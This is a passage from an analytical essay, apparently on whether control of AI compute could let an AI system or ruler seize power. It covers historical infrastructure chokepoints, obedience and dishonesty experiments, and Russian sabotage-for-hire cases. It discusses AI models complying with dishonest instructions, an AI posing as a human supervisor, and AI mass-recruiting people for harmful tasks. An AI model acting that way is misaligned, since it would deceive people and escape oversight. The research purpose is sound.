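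Meanwhile, a crash had concentrated railroad ownership. About a quarter of US railroad track went into bankruptcy after the panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged the pieces, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the mileage. Seven companies already own at least 78% of the world's AI compute, without a crash. A collapse in AI spending might therefore let the surviving companies buy hardware cheaply and own an even larger share.

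Railway workers could also stop the system, but not for long if the government took the owners' side. In 1894 the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, in support of a strike at the Pullman company. As many as 250,000 people stopped work, and traffic west of Chicago largely halted. The federal government obtained a court order against the union, sent in troops and jailed its leader, Eugene Debs. Lorries finally weakened the railways' power because they could reach farms that had no railway track.

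### Electricity holding companies

By 1932 eight groups controlled almost three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry. They did this with little of their own money by stacking companies, each controlling the one below it. If a fifth of each company's capital is in voting shares and the rest is in bonds and non-voting shares, half the voting shares, or a tenth of the capital, is enough for control.

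| Company | Total capital | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local utilities | $1,000 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Holding company that controls the utilities | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Holding company at the top | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |

An investor with $1 million therefore controls utilities worth $1 billion. In general, if v is the share of capital that carries votes and n is the number of layers, control costs (v/2)ⁿ of the total. The borrowing also magnifies losses, since a modest fall in the utilities' profits can wipe out the small investment at the top. Samuel Insull, who had built one of the largest groups from Chicago, lost it in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings.

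State regulators could limit what a local utility charged, but they could do much less about a holding company in another state that billed the utility for management and construction. The utility passed those costs on to its customers. President Roosevelt asked Congress to abolish most utility holding companies, and the industry responded with a flood of protest telegrams. A Senate investigation found that many of the telegrams were fake, with names taken from directories. A young telegraph messenger testified that a utility's agent had paid him a few cents for each signature he collected.

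The Public Utility Holding Company Act passed anyway, in August 1935. It made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, allowed no more than two of them above any utility, and required each group to shrink to one connected system, with some exceptions. Many companies refused to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938, and they fought the break-ups until the Court ruled against them again in 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

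This is the clearest example of an elected government dismantling private control of an essential service, and it suggests that a holder can be stopped in time. It helped that the crash had ruined the industry's reputation, that its assets were wires and power stations that could not leave the country, and that nobody thought breaking up the groups would let a foreign rival get ahead. The last condition does not hold for AI. The law did not reduce people's dependence on electricity. A household still had one supplier, but that supplier was now much smaller and a regulator could watch it.

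### Coal, oil and the workers in between

People other than owners and governments can also have power over fuel networks. In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues that how a fuel is transported determines who can interrupt its supply, and that this shaped how much ordinary people could demand.

Coal came from a few large fields and left them through narrow channels such as mine shafts, railways and ports. Huge numbers of workers had to gather where these channels met. Miners also had unusual freedom at work, because they cut coal in pairs in separate underground chambers, out of managers' sight, and they were willing to fight to keep that freedom. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for workers in major industries. Their strikes soon disrupted the factories, trains and power stations that burned coal,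 and by around 1900 miners, railwaymen and dockers had learned to strike together. Their power came as much from where they worked along coal's route as from their numbers or ideas.

A wave of coal strikes in 1889 persuaded the new German emperor to drop his chancellor's hard line on labour and support reforms. After the 1914 massacre of strikers at Ludlow, Colorado, the Rockefeller family hired Mackenzie King, later Canada's prime minister, to advise on managing workers. King warned that a joint stoppage of mines and railways would paralyse a nation "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". Mitchell argues that fear of such stoppages helped push industrial owners into accepting welfare programmes and votes for all, partly because these would calm workers.

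Oil takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same energy, because underground pressure brings it to the surface, and those workers stay above ground where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. Oil is also light enough to ship across oceans, whereas coal was seldom shipped that way. From the 1920s onwards, roughly 60–80% of oil was exported, while coal settled at about 15%. Coal networks branched from a single main line that a strike could block. Oil could take many routes, and a tanker could change destination at sea if a strike closed one port. Mitchell says that after the Second World War American planners used Marshall Plan money to move Western Europe from coal to Middle Eastern oil, partly to weaken its coal miners.

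Britain's navy had already made the same switch. Its best coal came from South Wales, where miners struck in 1911–12. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), which draws on Mitchell, cites those strikes as one of Winston Churchill's reasons for moving the fleet to oil. The navy then depended on foreign wells instead of Welsh miners, and in 1914 the government bought control of an oil company operating in Persia.

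Oil workers could still do damage at some sites. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut the K3 pumping station, which also supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipelines to the Mediterranean. After two weeks the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, and the police trapped them on the way. The station was as much of a chokepoint as any coal port, but it was in a desert, and no city lost its heating while the strikers held the station.

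Mitchell warns against inferring a country's politics directly from its fuel, and history supports him. New Zealand gave all adults the vote in 1893 with very little heavy industry, while Germany, with some of the world's biggest coalfields, became a parliamentary democracy only when it was losing the First World War. The evidence supports his argument about bargaining power better than his argument about democracy. In 1972 striking British miners caused blackouts in parts of the country and won their pay claim in seven weeks. In 1974 the prime minister called an election during another miners' strike and lost office. By 1984 the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations and arranged to burn more oil, and that year's strike failed after nearly twelve months. The stockpile was not the only reason, since many Nottinghamshire miners kept working, but it removed the time pressure that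 had made earlier strikes so effective.

A finished data centre is more like an oil terminal than a coalfield. It produces a great deal with few workers, and its owner can see everyone who enters. If Mitchell is right, those workers will find it harder than miners did to win concessions by walking out, except perhaps those with skills nobody else on the site has.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, the Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. Within days they also banned sales to the United States, and then to the Netherlands. By November Arab output was about 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in September, a loss of some 7% of world supply. The Gulf exporters raised their price from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 in January.

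The ban on selling oil to particular countries worked badly, for the reason Mitchell gives. Oil companies sent Arab oil to countries the producers still supplied and diverted other oil to the Netherlands and the United States, so all the importing countries shared the shortage. The harm came mainly from the general cut in output. American companies still owned most of Aramco, but it carried out the Saudi orders even against the American armed forces, because its wells were in Saudi Arabia.

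The embargo did change what some governments said. In November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end the occupation, and Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, said it might reconsider its relations with Israel. The producers then eased the cuts for both. The United States, the main target, pushed harder for a ceasefire settlement but kept arming Israel, and the producers ended the ban in March 1974 with most of the land still occupied. The producers had directed governments more than any cloud company has, but achieved far less than they originally demanded. *Fueling the neoliberal turn* (Smith-Nonini and Nonini, 2014) summarises Mitchell's later book as arguing that bankers, oil companies and American policymakers manipulated the crisis. If so, the price rise is weaker evidence of what the Arab governments could do alone.

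The importing countries then tried to reduce their need for oil. France decided in 1974 to build nuclear power stations as fast as it could, and nuclear power went from under a tenth of its electricity to about three-quarters by 1990. The United States ordered carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 1985, though nobody managed to replace petrol as the fuel for cars. Its utilities mostly stopped burning oil. Rich countries agreed to hold emergency stocks, and new fields opened in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC, the exporters' organisation, produced about half the world's oil in 1973 and less than a third in 1985, and the next year the price collapsed. It took about twelve years, and a second price shock in 1979, for the importers to reduce their dependence this far.

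### Wittfogel and the canals

Irrigation should be the clearest test of whether control of something essential is enough to make a despot, since few things are harder to do without than water. Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian of China and a former communist, argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that the great autocracies of Asia and the Middle East began with control of irrigation. In his account, no single village in a dry country beside a big river can build the canals and flood defences it needs. Thousands of people have to dig and clean at fixed times of year, so somebody has to count, summon, feed and direct them. Whoever does this gains an organisation that can also collect taxes, build roads and raise armies. No landowner, town or church has anything to match it, so nobody can check the ruler.

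Archaeologists who tested whether large irrigation canals gave rise to despotic states mostly found that the states came first. Robert McCormick Adams mapped ancient settlements and watercourses in southern Iraq and concluded that early farmers used small, local channels, and that large state canals appeared only after cities and kings. In Egypt, Karl Butzer found that the Nile's flood filled natural basins that local communities could manage themselves. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing described farmers in Bali who share water across whole valleys through a network of temples, without a royal water department, so large canals do not seem to require a despot.

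A narrower version of the theory still has support. In 2017 the economists Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender found that countries where irrigation raises harvests most are more autocratic even today. They used climate and soil to predict where irrigation would help most, so the result can't simply come from autocrats building more canals. They argue that landowners who controlled the water could keep everyone else poor and resist democracy. On this reading, water strengthened an elite that already had land and force. Similarly, the Starlink slowdown and the Chinese rare-earth controls seem to have got results because a state backed them.

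### How compute differs

Oilfields can't be moved, but any country with enough money, skilled people and time can try to make chips. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020, and the factory reached volume production only at the end of 2024, with lithography machines that still came from ASML. A monopoly on chips is therefore easier to break than one on oil, though breaking it would take about as long as oil importers needed to start reducing their dependence after 1973.

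Chips also lose their value quickly. Cable companies could earn money from the same line for decades, whereas the big technology companies write off their servers over five or six years. At the recent growth rate of the world's stock, an owner with a quarter of all AI compute who stopped buying would have less than 1% of the total after three years. A would-be ruler therefore can't rely on seizing a stock of chips, and has to keep the chipmakers, lenders and power companies cooperating year after year. Stockpiling chips is also a poorer defence than stockpiling coal, because coal from 1980 still burned well in 1984, while four-year-old chips would be much less capable than new ones. Losing access to new chips is still less sudden than losing oil, because the old machines keep running.

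The remaining difference is that distance matters less for compute. Britain had to send a ship to cut Germany's cables, and a flooded canal or blocked railway affects the people who live beside it, but a cloud company can lock out a customer on another continent from a desk. The customer can also switch to a rival on another continent if the rival has spare capacity. In Mitchell's terms, the compute network is shaped like a tree near the chip factory and like a grid near the user. Remote control also reduces the number of people who have to agree, since stopping the trains in 1894 took a quarter of a million workers and closing an account might take one administrator.

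### When operators comply and when they refuse

On 16 January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, a trader at the energy company Enron phoned a power station in Las Vegas that Enron controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron’s Power Plant Rigging* quotes a recording of the call, which identifies the trader only as Bill. He asked a worker named Rich to "get a little creative" and find a reason to shut down the station. Rich suggested maintenance, "like a forced outage type thing", and Bill said he had known he could count on Rich. The next day the 52-megawatt station was off for several hours while rolling blackouts hit about half a million homes and businesses.

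The shutdown broke an emergency order from the energy secretary to make power available. It probably made little difference to the blackouts, because the station's 52 megawatts were only about 0.1% of a system of more than 50,000 megawatts. An industry editor told CFO, a business magazine, that a station that size could not have moved prices. The case matters more for how easily Bill got Rich to agree. On the recording, Bill didn't offer Rich a bribe, threaten him or deceive him, since Rich helped invent the excuse. Rich was doing a favour for the company that bought his station's power, the shutdown sounded like routine maintenance, and the people who lost power were in another state. Enron controlled about 3,500 megawatts through contracts with more than a dozen plant owners, so it could have made many such calls. The recordings came out after Enron went bankrupt, because a small utility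 near Seattle was fighting it in court.

In March 1920, officials and workers in Berlin resisted a coup. A naval brigade of five or six thousand men marched into the city to overthrow the German republic and make Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The army's commanders would not defend the government, on the principle that German soldiers did not fire on German soldiers. The ministers fled, leaving behind a call for a general strike.

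Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, describes the morning of the putsch from inside the chancellery, where he was a senior civil servant. He collected the metal stamps that made government documents official and put them in his overcoat. When one of Kapp's men, with two soldiers carrying hand grenades, asked whether he would work for the new chancellor, Brecht said he knew only the constitutional one and left with the stamps. Kapp could occupy buildings but could not use them. The central bank refused to pay him, according to German History in Documents and Images, and by 15 March Berlin had no electricity, gas or water. As many as 12 million people were on strike across the country, and they stayed out despite death threats from Kapp's side. He gave up on 17 March, after four days.

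Selectorate theory explains why Kapp failed despite having so many troops. His winning coalition had to include bank officials and power-station workers because he could not replace them within days, but he had not asked for their support beforehand. A ruler whose waterworks and payment systems ran without staff would not have needed such workers' support.

Refusal was less heroic and less widespread than the story suggests. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic* describes the ministries' approach as "wait-and-see", and officials in the eastern provinces accepted Kapp. The generals who would not shoot at the rebels were also refusing orders, and their refusal let Kapp into Berlin. Brecht gives equal weight to the officials' loyalty, the workers' resistance and the shallowness of the plot. He also thinks the officials had an easy choice, because the lawful president was alive, free and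 telling them not to obey Kapp. In January 1933 the president himself appointed Hitler chancellor, so officials who kept their oath now had to obey Hitler. Most did, and the new government dismissed Brecht within days.

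## Experiments on people who are asked to carry out harmful instructions

The central bank in Berlin refused to pay Kapp in 1920, and a power-station worker in Las Vegas helped Enron invent an excuse for a shutdown in 2001. A few remembered cases cannot show how common either response is, because requests that came to nothing are rarely recorded. Psychologists and economists have measured this by making the same request of hundreds of people and counting how many comply. Their results are evidence about the people in premise 4, which says that people or machines can do the physical work that remains. Nearly all the results concern people who can see that they are doing something wrong, so they are little help in predicting the behaviour of unknowing intermediaries, who have no reason to refuse.

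### Milgram's shocks

Between August 1961 and May 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram paid members of the public to take part in what he called a study of learning at Yale University. Each volunteer acted as a teacher and read word pairs to a learner, who was really an actor. After every mistake the volunteer was told to press the next switch on a machine, which appeared to give the learner a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. In the standard version the volunteer heard recorded cries from the next room, and if the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter sitting nearby told them to go on.

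Of the 40 volunteers in that version, 25 continued to 450 volts. The better-known figure of 65% comes from near-identical versions in which 26 of 40 did. Psychiatrists who read the plan beforehand had expected about one person in 800 to go that far. Milgram ran 23 versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his handwritten records.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
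|---|---|
| Somebody else presses the switch; the volunteer only reads out the words | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Standard version, with the experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
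| The volunteer chooses the strength of the shock | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The two versions with an absent experimenter are the closest match to recruiting strangers online, and fewer than four in ten volunteers obeyed in either. Milgram also reported in his 1974 book that some volunteers who were left alone gave weaker shocks than they had been told to, then assured the experimenter by phone that they were following instructions. A remote instructor therefore has to worry about people who pretend to comply as well as those who refuse.

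Almost all the volunteers who only read out the words, 37 of them, continued even though they knew another person was giving the shocks. This is worrying because an instructor who can split a harmful job into parts may find that people readily accept the parts that don't feel like the harm itself.

Milgram never combined an absent experimenter with a secondary role. Haslam and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 21 of the versions, covering 740 volunteers, to separate the effects of the different features. In that model, an absent experimenter cut the odds of full obedience by about two-thirds, and a secondary role multiplied them about ninefold. Applying both effects to the standard version would raise the odds from 25:15 to roughly 5:1, or a little over 80% obedience. This extrapolation relies on a single group of 40 people in the secondary role, and the two features might not combine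 this way. It does suggest that the experimenter's distance is a smaller obstacle to obedience when the task looks minor.

Seeing other people refuse caused one of the largest drops in obedience. This makes a large workforce less reliable for anything the workers recognise as wrong, since they can see each other refuse. A recruiter who contacts people one at a time can keep them from seeing anyone refuse.

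Milgram's obedience rates are less reliable than their fame suggests. His notes indicate that volunteers found some versions of the experiment hard to take seriously, and anyone who guessed the shocks were fake was not agreeing to hurt somebody. Recordings also show the experimenter pressing people well beyond the four standard prompts in the published procedure.

### Later versions

Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated Milgram's experiment in 2006 with 70 adults but stopped it at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. In his basic condition, 70% of the volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. Of Milgram's volunteers who did continue, 79% went on to 450 volts, the maximum. At the same rate, about 55% of all the volunteers in Burger's basic condition would have reached 450 volts. Burger had screened out people whom the experiment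 might distress and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their $50.

Burger also had an actor refuse in front of some volunteers, and 63% of those volunteers were still ready to continue. This doesn't necessarily contradict Milgram's result. One person's refusal may not be enough to influence others, and Milgram used two refusers in an experiment that ran long enough for their example to have an effect.

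People have not become much less obedient since then. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience*, a 2025 study that also stopped at 150 volts, 36 of 40 volunteers who acted only as examiners pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of 40 who had first spent time teaching the learner. The difference fits the idea that people find it harder to harm someone they know, but with groups this small it could easily be chance.

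Some laboratories now use real shocks, which removes the doubt about whether volunteers believed the shocks were real. The shocks are mild, and in *When the brain says "No!"* volunteers earned an extra five euro cents for each one they gave. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers tested over several studies disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the victim. This low rate is consistent with the small payment and small harm, and it doesn't show how often people would refuse to carry out serious violence.

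*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* comes closest to the position of a human intermediary. The experimenter gave 40 participants orders to pass on to another person, who would give the shocks. Participants relayed the order to shock in about 25 of 30 cases (82%), though 12 of the 40 admitted to sometimes disobeying. When participants could decide what to order, they ordered a shock in only about 40% of trials. That rate was the same whether a human or a robot would carry out the order.

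### Why people go along

In 1974, Milgram explained his results by proposing that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation increasingly unconvincing.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue that people comply because they identify with the cause. They think Milgram's volunteers believed they were helping science and kept going as long as that mattered more to them than the learner did. Reicher, Haslam and Smith asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly a volunteer in each of 15 versions of the experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner, and the ratings correlated with how many people obeyed.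 Many of the psychologists presumably already knew the results, which weakens the test.

A later look at Burger's sessions gives the identification explanation better support. The last of the four standard prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the only one that is plainly an order, and nobody who heard it continued. A theory of blind obedience would predict the reverse. But in several experiments by Emilie Caspar, who wrote *A novel experimental approach*, people who acted under orders felt less responsible and showed less empathy for the victim than people who chose freely. Both could be true if identification gets people to start and the order makes what they do easier to live with.

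The disagreement matters for premise 4. If authority alone were enough, anyone who could imitate a boss or an official could command strangers. But if people need to believe in the purpose, an online instructor has to find people who already believe in it, persuade others to, or pay people.

### Paying people to cheat

Experiments on the effect of money usually study dishonesty, because researchers can pay people to be dishonest without anybody getting hurt. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which use a die-rolling game. A participant sees ten rolls of a die, reports them, and earns one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on, so reporting ten sixes earns 60 cents whatever the die showed.

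One set of experiments tested people who give instructions. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for every number, such as "if the die shows two, report six". About half were honest when they chose among sets of training examples, some honest and some not, and about 15% were honest when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". These results come from a study with 597 participants, and a second study with 801, in which delegation was optional, gave nearly the same results.

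Most people who would not lie for 60 cents, or explicitly instruct a machine to lie for them, were willing to turn a dial and leave the rest to the machine. The head of a company or government might likewise ask an AI system for a result without specifying the harmful steps, including any requests to the people who would have to carry them out. The number of harmful requests could then rise without anybody becoming more malicious.

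In another set of experiments, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for reporting die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether people were writing for a human or for a machine. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to AI models. These people earned five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. When the writer wanted every roll reported as a six, about 40% of them complied, while the AI models complied about 95% of the time.

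A second game imitated tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Among agents whose instruction was to declare nothing, the results were:

| | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| AI models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People complied fully much less often than machines did, but the table shows that the same share of each was completely honest. Many human agents compromised by cheating a charity a little. Whether that counts as resistance depends on the job, because cheating a little on tax still takes money from the Red Cross, but a half-hearted attempt at sabotage may leave a substation running.

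The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the machine figures are a poor guide to current systems. Köbis and colleagues also found that warnings reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message, which a dishonest user is unlikely to add. For premise 4, the comparison suggests that people who want a dishonest job done have less need to find others willing to do it if software can do it. Software does not replace a person who has to be physically present.

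An instructor can also choose whom to instruct. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing how candidates had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A recruiter who goes back to people who have said yes before can therefore get higher compliance than the average rate suggests.

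### When a machine does the asking

Whether people would act for an AI system also depends on whether they listen to machines. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this with advice in *Corrupted by Algorithms*. They paid 367 people to write short texts urging the reader either to be honest or to lie in a die game, and trained an AI model on those texts to write its own. Another 1,817 people, most of whom first read one piece of advice, each rolled a die in private and reported the result for up to £3.

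Honest reports would average 3.5. People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. The average rose to 4.59 after advice to lie from an AI and 4.58 after the same kind of advice from a human. Advice to be honest had no measurable effect, whether it came from an AI or a human. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie did not reduce lying, as their average was 4.61. When Leib and colleagues asked readers who had not been told the source to guess it, 401 of 803 were right, about what chance would give.

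The model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and is far weaker than any leading model of 2026. But the equal results may be due more to the game than to the model's skill, because people who cheat for their own gain may only want an excuse, which any source can provide.

Orders that hurt somebody else gave a different result. In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to cut the pay of an employee earning $38,500. After they proposed a cut, a human or AI supervisor told them to make the cut $4,151 because the employee was a single parent and would probably miss more work. Participants then made their final decision.

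Lanz and colleagues measured adherence as the distance a person moved towards the order, divided by the distance there was to move:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (ordered cut − first cut)

Average adherence was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. Someone who first proposed a $1,000 cut would therefore end up proposing about $1,980 after the human's order and about $1,760 after the AI's. The gap appeared again in the other three experiments. In the last one, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, and adherence was 0.40 for a human and 0.29 for an AI.

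Participants saw the AI supervisor as less able to think and feel, and Lanz and colleagues suspected that this explained the gap in adherence. The evidence for that is mixed. A human supervisor described as lacking empathy and foresight got no more adherence than the AI (0.26 against 0.27). But giving the AI a human name, a human voice and supposed emotions left adherence to its instructions at 0.27. The gap between human and AI supervisors was largest among people who said that they generally obey superiors without question, so a habit of obeying bosses does not seem to transfer to software.

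People in these experiments obeyed machine supervisors less than human ones, but this gap depends on their knowing that the supervisor is a machine. An AI system could hide this by sending messages under a human name, and readers in the advice experiment could not tell AI advice from human advice. The gap is also modest, at 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale where full obedience is 1. On average, neither kind of supervisor got people halfway to full obedience.

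*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could move people to act for a cause, which is what matters if Haslam and Reicher are right. The conversations were about real petitions, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. They raised the share of people who signed by more than ten percentage points, and made participants 11 points more likely to keep a donation with the organisation behind the petition when they could have switched it elsewhere. The effects on what people did were uncorrelated with the effects on what they believed. This is a problem for a simple version of the identification theory, because it means that an AI can sometimes get people to act without persuading them to believe in the cause.

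*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI was better at changing people's opinions in writing and at getting them to give real money to charity. Signing a petition or making a donation is lawful, quick and approved of by most people, so neither study shows that AI can talk somebody into a crime. They do show that an AI system without a face or a voice would not be at a disadvantage in the part of recruitment done through written messages. It would still have to find people willing to talk to it, whereas the participants in the petition study were paid to.

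### How many people can a recruiter ask?

A recruiter loses only time when someone refuses, but is in danger if that person then tells somebody. Few experiments have measured how often people report harmful requests. In one, published in 2012, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested 149 students in Amsterdam. The experimenter asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recommending a study that he had just described as disturbing and unsafe. About 77% wrote it, 14% refused, and 9% reported him to an ethics committee, which only required filling in a form.

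Suppose that each person a recruiter approaches independently agrees with probability a, reports the approach with probability s, or otherwise refuses quietly. The chance that nobody has reported after n approaches is (1 − s)ⁿ, so a report is more likely than not once this falls below one half. Quiet refusals add neither a recruit nor a report, so the chance of finding k recruits before the first report depends only on the people who agree or report. Each of them agrees with probability a / (a + s), which makes the chance (a / (a + s))ᵏ.

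In the table below, the share of people who agree comes from the experiments. Milgram's versions had no reporting, so the table uses an assumed rate of one in ten refusers reporting.

| Behaviour borrowed from | Agree | Report | Approaches until a report is more likely than not | Chance of one recruit before any report | Chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, experimenter present | 62.5% | 3.75% | 19 | 94% | 56% |
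| Milgram, phone number only | 22.5% | 7.75% | 9 | 74% | 5% |
| Milgram, two peers refuse | 10% | 9% | 8 | 53% | under 1% |
| Amsterdam students | 76.5% | 9.4% | 8 | 89% | 31% |

At the rates for an absent instructor, a recruiter would probably find one willing person before being reported, but would almost certainly be reported before finding ten. This result depends heavily on the guess about how many refusers report. If only one in a hundred did, the recruiter could approach about 90 people before a report became likely, and would have a 71% chance of finding ten recruits before being reported.

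These percentages don't show how many people would commit a real crime. The volunteers risked no prosecution, and many could reasonably assume that a university would not let them do anything terrible. The experiments usually lasted less than an hour, so volunteers had no chance to reconsider overnight. Far more people would probably refuse to commit arson, since they could go to prison. But a recruiter can also make refusal less likely by offering thousands of dollars, where Köbis and colleagues offered 60 cents, and by looking for people who are in debt or angry, where the researchers tried to match the general population. No ethics board would allow an experiment that could settle which of these effects is larger, so police and court records of strangers recruited online are better evidence on that question.

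The calculation also assumes that the recruiter asks people one at a time and stops when somebody reports. Software could ask many people at once. At the rates for the absent instructor, a thousand messages sent in the same hour would bring about 225 acceptances and 78 reports. The reports would make secrecy impossible, but they would protect the target only if the police connected them and acted before any of the 225 had done the job. If the task takes one person an evening, the police might not act in time.

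## Criminal cases of strangers hired online for sabotage and fraud

Police and court records show how people act when the crime is real and they risk prison. For several years Russian intelligence services, fraud gangs and North Korea have used the internet to recruit people in other countries for physical or legal work. These cases test premise 4 when a distant human gives the instructions. The recruiters found plenty of people for tasks that took an evening or could be done in a spare room. For harder jobs they relied mostly on people they already knew or had tested.

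### Sabotage for hire in Europe

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024, with recruits carrying out most of the rest. So hiring strangers was partly a substitute for trained people Russia could no longer station abroad.

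The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, keeps a database of the recruits. Its report *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part in them. About 95% of these people had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Eleven were under 18, and the youngest was 16. The largest group came from former Soviet states and had settled elsewhere in Europe. Most of them were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed or in debt. Forty-four of the 172 (26%) had criminal records. About half did not live in the country they attacked, and most of those earned only a few hundred euros. People who took on bigger attacks often got several thousand.

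Handlers often began with a small task, then offered more pay for more serious ones. *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, describes a Moldovan man who set fire to a village shop in Estonia in January 2025 as a test. His next job was to set fire to Slava Ukraina, a restaurant in Tallinn. He brought along a cousin, who did not know that Russian military intelligence was behind the job. Police caught both men in Italy. An Estonian court sentenced the man to six and a half years in prison and his cousin to two and a half, of which the cousin had to serve six months.

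*Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* reports that, of the 110 incidents in an earlier version of the ICCT database, attackers carried out 89 and 21 were foiled. Most were arson or vandalism, and an attack that is carried out may still do little damage. In 2024, for example, a Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn equipment made for Ukraine's army but failed to set it alight.

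Estimates of the scale of Russian sabotage in Europe vary widely. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that sabotage almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). For the first half of 2025, Small Wars Journal (2025) cites a database with only four cases of actual or attempted sabotage. IISS, which seems to count a wider range of activity, recorded 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025 alone. According to its latest figures, reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 in the year to September 2026, and incidents with explosives rose from 4 to 11.

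The sabotage has not achieved Russia's aims. IISS found no significant cut in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

Just before midnight on 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, while a third man waited in a car with the driver. The companies inside sent parcels to Ukraine, including Starlink equipment. Sixty firefighters attended, people in nearby flats had to leave their homes, and a lorry driver parked beside the building tried to put the fire out. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million of damage.

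*Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the judge's sentencing remarks at the Central Criminal Court, describes how the Leyton arson was arranged. In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, joined an online chat channel of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain banned as a terrorist group that September. Anonymous accounts offered him money for "missions". He passed the Leyton job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend from college, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. Earl was therefore the only one who dealt with the Russian side, and most of the others already knew the person who asked them.

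Mensah said he had been offered £20,000, and Reeves expected £8,000. Whoever ran the Wagner accounts thought the attack was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The only payment anyone admitted receiving was €5,000 in cryptocurrency, which Earl mentioned to a psychiatrist. The judge gave the five men a total of 42 years in custody for the fire alone.

The prosecution accepted that only Earl knew of the warehouse's connection with Ukraine when it burned. Reeves said he had been told the target was a "bad person". The defence argued that men who did not know the purpose should not get longer sentences for a terrorist connection. The judge disagreed, and compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without asking what is in it. If the case holds medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is more serious, even though the burglar did not know. She did count their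 ignorance as mitigation.

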